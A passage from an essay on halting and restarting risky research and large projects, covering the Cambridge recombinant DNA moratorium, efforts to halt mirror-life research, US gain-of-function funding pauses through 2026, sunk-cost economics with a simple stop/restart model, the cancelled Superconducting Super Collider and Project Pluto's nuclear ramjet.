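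The meeting also drew a narrow group, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until it was over. According to the Harvard International Review, some participants feared heavy legislation if they failed to agree. The article's history is imprecise in places, but that fear was certainly useful to NIH later. In Cook-Deegan's summary, Fredrickson told scientists who disliked the NIH committee that the alternative was what Congress had in mind.

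The pause could end because the question was narrow. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Cook-Deegan compares this with research on human fetuses and embryos, where no experiment could settle the dispute because it was about moral status. Congress and successive administrations fought over that research for more than twenty years, and the ban on federal money for in vitro fertilisation research pushed the work into private centres.

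The larger questions came up again in June 1980, when the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations in the United States wrote to President Carter that no government body was properly addressing the ethics of genetic engineering. NIH's committee later took on reviewing human gene therapy, a subject Asilomar had left out.

It is easier to judge whether outsiders could have handled even the safety question, because the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took it up. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work there, and the council held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The moratorium was later extended by another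 three months.

The council appointed a board of residents to study the matter. According to Cambridge Day, its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides. In December they agreed that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed by the board's work.

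The council made the recommendations law in February 1977. It banned experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and created a city committee to oversee the rest, according to *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance referred to institutions "proposing to use the recombinant DNA technology", so as worded it applied regardless of who funded the work, closing within the city a gap that Congress left open elsewhere.

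The moratorium displaced some work. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, then an assistant professor at Harvard, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy.

The Cambridge board's example can reassure scientists who fear that outsiders would simply ban their work. Its members mastered the safety question in four months, which also weakens the case for excluding outsiders from Asilomar.

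### Mirror life: stopping before anyone starts

Biologists are now trying to stop the development of mirror bacteria before anyone makes one. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria might fail against it, and it could then spread through people, crops and wild animals.

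In December 2024 a group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. As in 1974, some of the scientists were giving up their own plans, and the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) says several had once hoped to create such bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no research group actively trying to make a mirror organism, though the EU, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

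The scientists and funders have so far handled mirror bacteria much as biologists handled recombinant DNA in 1974, but they cannot end the halt in the same way. After Asilomar, biologists continued their work in secure laboratories, under rules that were relaxed as experience grew. The 2024 group opposed making mirror bacteria however tight the security, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that learning from experience would offer little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and once the first organism exists it may already be too late to contain it.

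It is also hard to say where the halt should begin. Mirror versions of single molecules are not alive, and they could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields makes a mirror cell easier to build, even if nobody in either field wants one. Ireland quotes a March 2026 warning from the United Nations' scientific advisers that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. If the halt covers only the last step, laboratories can keep improving those parts, but extending it to the parts would also stop medical research.

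Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists see no sense in calling for a moratorium so long before anyone knows whether mirror life is possible. Experts quoted by Ireland think it is 10 to 30 years away.

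The discussion of mirror life has at least moved beyond biologists sooner than the recombinant DNA debate did in the 1970s. The Carnegie Endowment describes an international working group that is drafting policy to prevent mirror life. But the people who raised the alarm still play a large part in organising the debate, convening meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund also supported the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

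The halt has been easy to keep so far because funders lose almost nothing by refusing to pay for an organism that nobody can yet build. It would be harder to keep if the parts became cheap and a well-funded laboratory decided that the warning was exaggerated. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warning or believe they can control the risk. They want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. No single funder today has the reach that NIH had over recombinant DNA, when even Charles Thomas, who thought the danger was imaginary, needed its money.

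## How a funding pause on risky virus research ended and came back

Gain-of-function research can make pathogens more dangerous. Supporters expect it to give earlier warning of natural pandemics and to help with vaccines, while critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Some of this work has stopped three times since 2012, first because researchers chose to stop and then twice because the US government withheld funding. Work resumed after the first two halts, but the third was still in force in November 2026.

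### The influenza researchers' moratorium

Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made H5N1 influenza able to spread between ferrets. When their results became known in 2011, people argued about whether journals should publish them and whether anyone should have done the experiments. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

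The influenza researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year because they were waiting for governments to decide how such work should be done. The biologists of 1974 had tied their pause to a meeting of their own. The influenza researchers ended their moratorium in January 2013. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the US government did not release its new policies until 21 February.

NIH had funded studies of this kind, and its leaders defended them in public. Wain-Hobson reviews what they wrote in *The Fauci factor*. In December 2011, NIH director Francis Collins published a newspaper article called "A flu risk worth taking" with Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's institute for infectious diseases, and another colleague. In November 2012, while the moratorium was still in place, Fauci repeated that the benefits outweighed the risks. He accepted that scientists had to answer the public's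 concerns but warned that the discussion might delay or stop important experiments.

Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against this research, and he is scathing about Fauci's argument. He objects that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the controversy began. The government commissioned such a comparison only after it had stopped the research a second time.

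### What the government stopped in October 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents with dangerous pathogens, and Selgelid lists some involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. The accidents were unrelated to the ferret experiments, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories could be trusted to contain a dangerous virus. On 17 October the White House announced an immediate pause on new funding, and NIH notified applicants the same day in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

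The government could move that fast because it was withholding its own money, which didn't require a vote in Congress or the researchers' consent. But this gave it no control over work that other people paid for.

The pause covered only experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Laboratories could still study and test natural strains of these viruses, unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The U.S. government could also add other pathogens later, after consulting the agencies that funded the work.

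This definition depended on forecasting what an experiment would do to a virus. Nobody can be sure of that in advance, so a scientist and an official had to agree on what it was reasonable to expect. Any definition of this kind will cover some work that nobody meant to stop, so it needs a way to exempt that work. In 2014, the exception for urgent research served this purpose.

The pause affected 18 federally funded projects and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so it was small even within the United States. Seven of the 18 later received exemptions, which left 11.

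MERS was killing people at the time, and some of the exempted projects may have been as urgent as the rules required, so the number of exemptions doesn't show that officials were too generous. The exemption process was still weak, because the head of the funding agency decided which projects were urgent, and the agency had already judged those projects worth funding.

### Three years to write a policy

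The planners expected the new policy that would end the pause to take nine months. In the first six, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, would draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them. Writing and publishing the policy would take another three.

The board began work that October. Its members heard about the laboratory accidents, but also about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which the minutes record as a reminder of why scientists need to study dangerous pathogens (NSABB, 2014). NIH commissioned a long study of risks and benefits from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Wain-Hobson complains that the study was mostly about biological risks and never weighed them against the supposed benefits.

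The board delivered its final report in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. It found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The policy then took another 19 months instead of three. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House issued guidance on how each department should develop its own review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, finished its review policy that December, and NIH lifted the pause on December 19.

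Relative to the plan, the policy stage overran by much more than the scientific stage. The board had a hard question to answer, but the government had the board's answer by the middle of 2016, and researchers still had to wait for the paperwork.

The condition for ending the pause explains both how long it lasted and how it ended. The government had promised to adopt a policy, not to show that the research was safe or that its benefits outweighed its risks, so it could meet the condition while scientists still disagreed about both. Anyone who wanted the experiments stopped for good had to get a ban written into the policy. Otherwise, the research would resume as soon as the policy was ready.

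Until then, the research stayed stopped because the policy was unfinished, and no official had to decide in 2015 or 2016 to continue the pause. Deadlock had also kept the supersonic airliner stopped, but its supporters needed a majority in Congress, while the virus researchers needed only an executive policy, which officials were already writing.

If the pause had been set to expire after a year, the research would have resumed in October 2015, seven months before the board reported. An end date protects researchers from slow officials, but it also lets officials avoid a decision by waiting for the pause to expire. The 2012 moratorium was set to last 60 days and continued past that only because the researchers chose to extend it.

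### The review that replaced the pause

Under the framework of December 2017, a panel at HHS reviewed proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before NIH could fund them. These were pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that someone had made more dangerous. NIH decided which proposals fitted that description, so the panel saw only those that NIH referred to it.

Scientists who wanted tighter control thought the rules left out too much. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, a policy article written during the government's review of its rules, found "substantial gaps" in the framework and in a 2012 policy on research that others could misuse as a weapon. Some critics called for an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Others warned against restrictive rules.

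Covid made the argument much more bitter. Parker (2024) told a Senate committee that the virus may have emerged from a laboratory incident. The United States had paid for studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses, though those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes covid. People still dispute where the pandemic came from, but the possibility of a laboratory accident was enough to reopen the debate over the rules on gain-of-function research.

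The review of the rules began at the start of 2022 and led to a new policy in May 2024. The policy merged the separate policies into one and would require special review for more studies. It was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave universities a year to prepare.

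### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, one day before that date, President Trump issued an executive order on the safety of biological research. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. By then, federally funded institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). In July 2025, the CRS (2025) could not say whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

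NIH again acted within days. On 7 May, it stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and said it planned to suspend existing funding (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH said it would terminate funding for such work in foreign "countries of concern" and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was ready.

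The 2025 order covered far more research than the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus. The order applied to any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven outcomes that could make research on one dangerous, such as resistance to treatment or the ability to infect new hosts. Several experts thought the wording was vague enough to cover useful, low-risk studies, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist there who had long wanted stricter oversight, cautiously supported the order.

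The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. NIH's suspension was therefore a second conditional pause that lasted longer than scheduled because the government had not finished writing the rules that would end it.

### A ban and a pause in one policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the work into two classes. The government will no longer fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research. "Potential" dangerous research can receive funding if a new review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The end of the 2014 pause released everything that NIH had stopped, but when this suspension ends, only some projects may go ahead, and others will permanently lose federal support.

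It will be hard to tell the two classes apart. Research counts as dangerous if it carries a "substantial risk" of one of the seven results and could also seriously harm society. It counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect such a result with a "non-trivial likelihood". Reviewers have to decide whether a risk is substantial or only non-trivial before anyone has done the experiment.

Reviewers should also weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm, according to a footnote to the definition. In 2014 a useful project that fell under the definition needed an exemption, whereas a reviewer can now reach much the same result by deciding that the project is not dangerous. Emergencies and national security cases still have a faster procedure, in which the body should finish its review within 30 days instead of the usual 90.

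Lipsitch, who had moved to Stanford, said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Another scientist thought the policy was intended to discourage research, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined criteria for what counts as dangerous.

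The main American society of microbiologists opposed the policy, arguing that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

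In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes almost all of the policy, including its grey areas. He argues that no list can anticipate everything biologists will try, so somebody has to judge the hard cases. He has a point, and a fixed list would also give researchers an incentive to work just outside it. But the quality of those judgments depends on who makes them, and in 2014 the people making them ran the agencies that funded the research.

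The policy only partly fixes that. The new body will include outside experts as well as officials, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. It will review proposals for the whole government, so NIH will no longer send its cases to a panel in its own department. But the funding agencies set up the body and receive its recommendations, and most cases will reach it only if a scientist first declares that the research might be dangerous.

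NIH's recombinant DNA rules had the same weakness, and the breach at UCSF in 1977 stayed secret for months because of it. The 2026 policy gives researchers stronger reasons to be honest. Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institutions can lose federal money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

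### The research that federal money does not reach

A university that takes federal money for life sciences must now look for dangerous research on its premises that someone else funds, and report it every year to its main federal funder. In 2014 the government only asked researchers doing such work to stop. It still cannot order them to stop, but it should now at least learn what they are doing.

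A company that takes no federal money has no duty to report anything. The government "strongly encourages" it to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could count against it if it later seeks federal money, but that warning means little to a firm with no such plans. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous research by American organisations would take a new law. An interagency group is to look into further rules for private work, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) described no such rules in its summary of 17 November.

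The government also exempted most computer work from the ban. For now, even a laboratory that has lost its funding for experiments may use models to design new forms of biological agents, as long as it doesn't plan to make a dangerous agent from the design and no foreign institution or person of concern is involved. OSTP will convene a group to follow developments where biology and AI meet.

The US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its definition of dangerous research, so federal agencies may not fund it. The scientists who had raised the alarm could not have imposed that restriction alone. The suspended virus projects are a harder test of whether the policy will last, because scientists were already doing that work and some want to resume it.

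### Where the suspension stood in late 2026

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 28 July, kept every flagged project on hold. NIH would lift the suspension once agencies had published their guidance and the review body had been set up, and would then handle the flagged projects under the new policy. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance for research institutions by 17 November.

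In mid-November researchers were still waiting for the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described it as forthcoming and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The suspension had by then lasted about 17 months, less than half as long as the 2014 pause, but this time the government had also decided in advance not to resume funding some of the work.

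That decision is not permanent either. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years, and a future president could replace it without asking Congress, as Trump did with the 2024 policy.

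## What it costs to stop a project and to start it again

The cost of stopping a project affects whether anyone orders a halt, and the cost of restarting it affects how long the halt lasts. NIH ended its first funding pause on risky virus research by issuing a notice. Congress could not have brought back the supersonic airliner so easily, because by May 1971 Boeing had dispersed its design team and closed the factory. Sunk costs, the money already spent, often influence decisions to stop or restart a project, though they should not.

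### Why sunk costs should not count, and why they do

Whether to continue a project should depend on how much more it will cost to finish and what it will be worth when finished. Past spending may have paid for a tunnel or a trained team that makes the rest of the work cheaper, but the remaining cost already includes that saving, so treating the spending as a further reason to continue counts it twice.

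In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people can ignore sunk costs. They sold season tickets at a university theatre in Ohio to the first 60 buyers, charging each $15, $13 or $8 at random. They told those who paid less that the discount was a promotion. They excluded six people buying as couples, which left groups of 18, 19 and 17. After each play, they collected the colour-coded ticket stubs to compare the groups' attendance.

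Everyone had the same tickets, so the price they paid should have made no difference to how often they went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those given a $2 discount and 3.29 for those given a $7 discount. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is modest, because the early difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the larger discount had hardly more effect than the smaller one.

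Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. Students imagined running an airline that had finished 90 per cent of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed spending $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. Being so close to the end may partly have attracted the first group, so the money already spent may not explain the whole gap. When the story was about somebody else's company, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 per cent. In a separate test about a choice between two ski trips, students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course did no better than the others.

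Arkes and Blumer think people carry on with a project because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted money. They quote two senators who argued in 1981 that it would be wasteful to abandon a half-built waterway after spending $1.1 billion on it. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but the senators must have expected the argument to persuade people.

### Jobs in many districts

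Spending on a project also means that some people would lose out if it stopped. *The Technology Pork Barrel*, by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, examines six American technology programmes that relied on government money. "Pork barrel" is the American term for public spending that politicians support because it brings money to their own districts. According to a summary in *The American Prospect*, Cohen and Noll argue that the political pressure to keep spending is strongest once a project is running, because by then it employs people who would lose their jobs if it closed.

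Clinch River was a planned demonstration reactor in Tennessee. It was a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses, and planners in the 1960s expected uranium to run short. By 1975 a shortage no longer looked likely, Cohen told Michaud in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. But the project had subcontractors all over the country, and the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As the cost grew, the government cut the research that might have improved a later breeder reactor.

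Some companies have deliberately relied on people's reluctance to abandon a project after a lot of money has been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because he thought nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion project.

Workers who defend a project to keep their jobs, and members of Congress who defend it to keep votes, are trying to avoid a future loss, so they are not making the sunk-cost mistake. Their reasons may be rational even if the project is a bad use of public money.

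### A simple model of stopping and restarting

Let V be the value of the finished project, C the remaining cost of finishing it, K the one-off cost of stopping, and R the cost of restarting, which is added to C.

Let V be the value of the finished project, C the remaining cost of finishing it, K the cost of stopping it, and R the added cost of restarting it. While the project is running, finishing it brings V − C and stopping it brings −K, so it makes sense to stop if V is less than C − K. Once the project has stopped, K is a sunk cost too. Restarting then brings V − C − R and staying stopped brings nothing, so it makes sense to restart only if V is greater than C + R. The money spent before the halt is the same under every choice, so it doesn't affect either decision.

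With invented figures of 500 for C, 100 for K and 600 for R, the stopping point is 400 and the restarting point is 1,100.

| Value of finishing (invented figures) | If the project is running | If the project has been halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350 | Stop, and lose 100 instead of 150 | Leave it |
| 450 | Finish, and lose 50 instead of 100 | Leave it |
| 900 | Finish, and gain 400 | Leave it, since restarting would lose 200 |
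| 1,200 | Finish, and gain 700 | Restart, and gain 100 |

If the project's value, V, drops to 350, the owner should stop. If V then rises to 900, the owner should leave the project closed, even though a project at the same stage that had never stopped would be well worth finishing. A halt can therefore last through a large recovery in the project's value without anyone showing restraint.

In 1971 Edward Boland compared the cost of finishing the airliner's two prototypes (C) with the cost of stopping (K). By his figures the difference, C − K, was $322 million, so finishing made sense if the prototypes were worth more than that.

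The gap between the stopping and restarting points is K + R. If both costs were close to zero, as they might be for an AI company that still has its model weights and chips, the gap would almost disappear. The company would then have reason to resume as soon as the work looked worthwhile again.

### What uncertainty adds

In the model, the owner knows V, but in practice V is usually a guess that changes from year to year. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. The firm should enter the market at one price and leave only at a much lower one. Between the two prices, it should stay as it is, whether active or idle. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the firm's behaviour depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

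Uncertainty widens the gap. Because leaving is expensive to reverse, an active firm has reason to wait in case the price recovers. An idle firm also has reason to wait, in case a high price falls again. Dixit found a significant gap even when the sunk costs of entering and leaving were small. In the invented example, this uncertainty would push the stopping point below 400 and the restarting point above 1,100. Some managers who seem to be wasting money on a failing business may therefore be sensibly keeping an option open. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992) gives evidence that firms behave this way, including the long periods they operate at a loss before closing.

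Uncertainty can also lead a firm to abandon a research project sooner. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a firm that does not know whether or when its research will succeed. As profitability falls, such a firm may do best to abandon the research quickly, sometimes while it still expects a profit. For a half-built machine that still needs research, uncertainty could therefore favour either continuing or stopping.

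The model also leaves out politics and rivals. It has one owner who bears all the costs and gets all the benefits, but a legislature has hundreds of members who value a project differently. V can drop if a competitor finishes first. C is only an estimate, and it may rise faster than the work gets done.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

That last problem was severe for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, near Waxahachie, south of Dallas. Magnets would steer two proton beams in opposite directions around a 54-mile ring and make them collide, so that physicists could study the basic constituents of matter. The Reagan administration wanted it to restore American leadership in particle physics.

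The Department of Energy estimated in 1987 that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996. By January 1991 the estimate was $8.25 billion, with completion in 1999. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, Rezendes (1993) of GAO, Congress's audit office, gave Congress a higher figure. He added about $1.2 billion that the department had left out, including $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions. The government's plan to save money by spending less each year would add at least another $1.6 billion, because it would delay completion by three years and the project would have to pay for overheads and inflation during that time. The laboratory calculated that it could not finish the collider if federal funding never exceeded $550 million a year.

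In April 1992, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep paying as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not contribute. Congress cancelled the project 18 months later.

The prediction depended on the collider's price staying close to what was expected, but the price rose. About $2 billion had been spent by October 1993, and the Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* put the revised total at $10 billion to $11 billion. That left $8 billion to $9 billion to pay, well over the whole 1987 estimate. The remaining cost, C, had grown while the work went on, though inflation accounts for some of the increase because these figures use the prices of the years in which the money would be spent.

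### Why Congress stopped it

In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with building the collider. In October 1993 it voted almost two to one against a bill that included $640 million for the project, according to the American Institute of Physics. Like the airliner, the collider needed a new appropriation every year.

Opponents could argue against the project on cost without disputing the physics. Sherwood Boehlert, one of their leaders in the House, called it good science that the country could not afford, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). Congress was under heavy pressure to cut the budget deficit, and auditors had repeatedly criticised the project's management. The department had also promised large foreign contributions. It sought $1.7 billion but had received only about $15 million by December 1992.

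A large contribution from Japan might have saved the collider. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) describes a draft letter from President Clinton asking the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. Clinton never sent it. His advisers had opposed sending it, partly because it might suggest that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia.

The collider also had few defenders for its budget. Texas had beaten 25 other states to host it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology*, and about 2,000 people were working on it in 1993. The space station had many of the same problems, but AIP thought it survived because it provided more jobs and spread them more widely.

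Of the 113 first-term House members who voted, 81 opposed the collider. They had not approved the earlier spending, so they had no past decision of their own to defend. The airline questionnaire suggests this could have made stopping easier, but many had also campaigned on cutting government spending, which is enough to explain their votes.

### What closing it cost

Stopping the project saved almost nothing in the first year, because Congress gave the Department of Energy $640 million to close it, the same amount the department would have spent on building it. The department also had $95 million left over from the year before, for a total of $735 million.

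Nobody had a firm estimate of the closing cost when Congress voted to end the Super Collider. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) reports that the estimate fell from a rough $1.1 billion in October 1993 to $695 million in February 1994 and $568 million in March. The real saving was smaller than that drop, because the later estimates left out any settlement with Texas, which officials had listed among the costs behind the first figure. But some of the drop did reflect real savings. For example, an earlier contractor had planned to refill the tunnel, and technical consultants advised that letting it fill with water would be cheaper and better.

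The shutdown involved about 15 miles of tunnels and access shafts, 1,278 subcontracts to consider ending, and 2,595 employees eligible for severance packages that included 60 days' pay and $15,000 to help with the disruption. The department let two subcontracts run to completion because ending them would have cost more. The larger needed another $544,000 of work, but closing it would have cost an estimated $632,000. In the model's terms, the cost of stopping (K) was greater than the cost of finishing (C), so it made sense to finish the parts even though the machine had been cancelled.

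Texas wanted a $539 million refund for its contribution to the collider. It received a settlement worth $720 million, but only $145 million was cash, and most of the rest was land, buildings and equipment (American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider*). In its *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request*, the Department of Energy expected the money Congress had already provided to cover both the settlement and the closure.

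K was therefore at most about $0.7 billion, less than a tenth of the remaining cost. Subtracting it from C gives a stopping point of roughly $7.3 billion to $8.3 billion. Congress was right to cancel the collider if the discoveries and other benefits were worth less than that to the United States. Those benefits have no market price, and the physicists who wanted the machine clearly valued them very differently from the members who voted against it.

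### The work went on at CERN

The United States never resumed the project. The settlement had given Texas much of the site, and the department was offering its other programmes most of the equipment it had kept. Restarting would have meant replacing these and recruiting a new team. No estimate of the restart cost seems to exist, but Riordan and his co-authors estimate that creating a new laboratory in Texas cost about $2 billion more than building beside an existing one would have. Recreating that laboratory might have cost a similar amount.

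Europe was meanwhile planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would collide protons at 14 trillion electron volts, compared with 40 trillion for the American design, and reuse CERN's 17-mile tunnel. After the cancellation, the LHC was the only candidate for a new collider of this kind.

The LHC also went over budget. Its estimated cost rose by more than half between 1996 and 2009, and the full price, including labour and equipment from the participating countries, approached $10 billion. But its funding did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. CERN's council, which represents the member governments and usually works by consensus, dealt with a large overrun in 2001 without ending the project. More than 20 nations had committed money before the council gave final approval in 1996, which made the LHC harder to abandon, much as the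 treaty between Britain and France had done for Concorde.

CERN was planning the LHC before Congress cancelled the SSC, so the LHC was a rival programme rather than displaced American work. But more than 1,500 physicists, students, engineers and other staff from American institutions worked on its two large detectors, and the United States helped pay for the LHC.

Physicists using the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, with the machine running at about half its design energy. Finding that particle, or whatever else gives elementary particles their mass, had been a main reason for building the SSC. The halt still saved American money, as most of its supporters in Congress wanted, but it would have been a failure for anyone who wanted to prevent the research itself.

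The discovery also made a restart less valuable, though the American machine would have reached much higher energies. A chemical manufacturer bought the Texas site the same year, according to *October 1993*, a history from the American Physical Society.

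## Nuclear rockets and ramjets that worked and lost their purpose

In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States developed two nuclear engines, one for a missile and the other for a spacecraft. Engineers had run both at full power on the ground before their programmes ended. By contrast, when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, most of the machine had not been built and its price was still rising. But by the time the nuclear engines worked, almost no one who controlled a budget wanted the missile or the space mission.

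### Heating a gas with a reactor

In both engines, a nuclear reactor heated gas, which expanded and shot out of a nozzle at the back, pushing the vehicle forward.

The rocket carried its gas as liquid hydrogen, which suits the job because its molecules are so light. The speed of a rocket's exhaust varies roughly with the square root of the ratio of its temperature to its molecular weight. Hydrogen has a molecular weight of 2, while a chemical rocket that burns hydrogen with oxygen mostly expels steam, which has a molecular weight of 18. At the same temperature, hydrogen exhaust should therefore be about three times as fast, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the rocket reactors, puts the advantage at nearly triple. A flame can burn hotter than a reactor core can survive, so in practice the hydrogen exhaust is about twice as fast, at roughly 8 kilometres a second against 4.4.

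That saves a lot of propellant on a long trip. The speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. To gain 8 kilometres a second, a chemical rocket must start as about 84 per cent propellant and a nuclear one as about 63 per cent, which leaves the nuclear rocket more than twice the share of its mass for everything else. The reactor and its shielding take up some of this, so the engine is worth having mainly for heavy loads going a long way. In the 1960s that meant, above all, sending people to Mars.

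The ramjet carried no propellant. Its forward motion forced air into the front, and the reactor heated that air. It worked only at high speed, so ordinary rockets would have launched it. It could then have flown for at least a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964). Because it carried no crew, it needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding, compared with more than 100,000 for a nuclear-powered aircraft.

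### Project Pluto

In January 1957 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear work, assigned development of the ramjet to a laboratory in Livermore, California, as Project Pluto. The ramjet would power a missile that no air defence of the time could have stopped. The missile would carry several hydrogen bombs and fly at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet.

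The main difficulty was finding a reactor material that could work in a stream of air at about 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, where metals lose their strength and graphite deteriorates. The engineers chose beryllium oxide, a ceramic that could stand the heat but was very brittle. Much of the project's money went into making it tougher and designing a reactor that would hold together.

To test the engine on the ground, engineers had to reproduce the rush of air it would meet in flight. At the Nevada site, they stored a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe. They then blew it into the reactor at about a ton a second, heating it on the way by passing it over 14 million hot steel balls (Nevada National Security Site, 2023).

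The first reactor, Tory II-A, ran for a few seconds on 14 May 1961. The second, Tory II-C, was light enough to fly and ran at full power for five minutes in May 1964. The Nevada site gives its power as 513 megawatts, though other accounts give 461.

No serious technical failure explains why Pluto ended, though Air & Space Forces Magazine overstated the project's record when it called it essentially perfect. In January 1961 a clamp broke and a nozzle flew 480 feet. Soon afterwards the railway vehicle carrying Tory II-A broke loose and hit a concrete bunker. The engineers repaired the damage.

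### Why success made Pluto easier to stop

The AEC asked for $8 million for Pluto in the 1965 budget. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a group of senators and representatives who supported the project, cut the request by $1.5 million. That left enough to finish testing the Tory II-C reactor but not to start on another. The committee thought there was little more to learn from ground tests, and it wanted to force the Pentagon to decide whether to fly the engine. Flight tests would have cost $200 million to $500 million.

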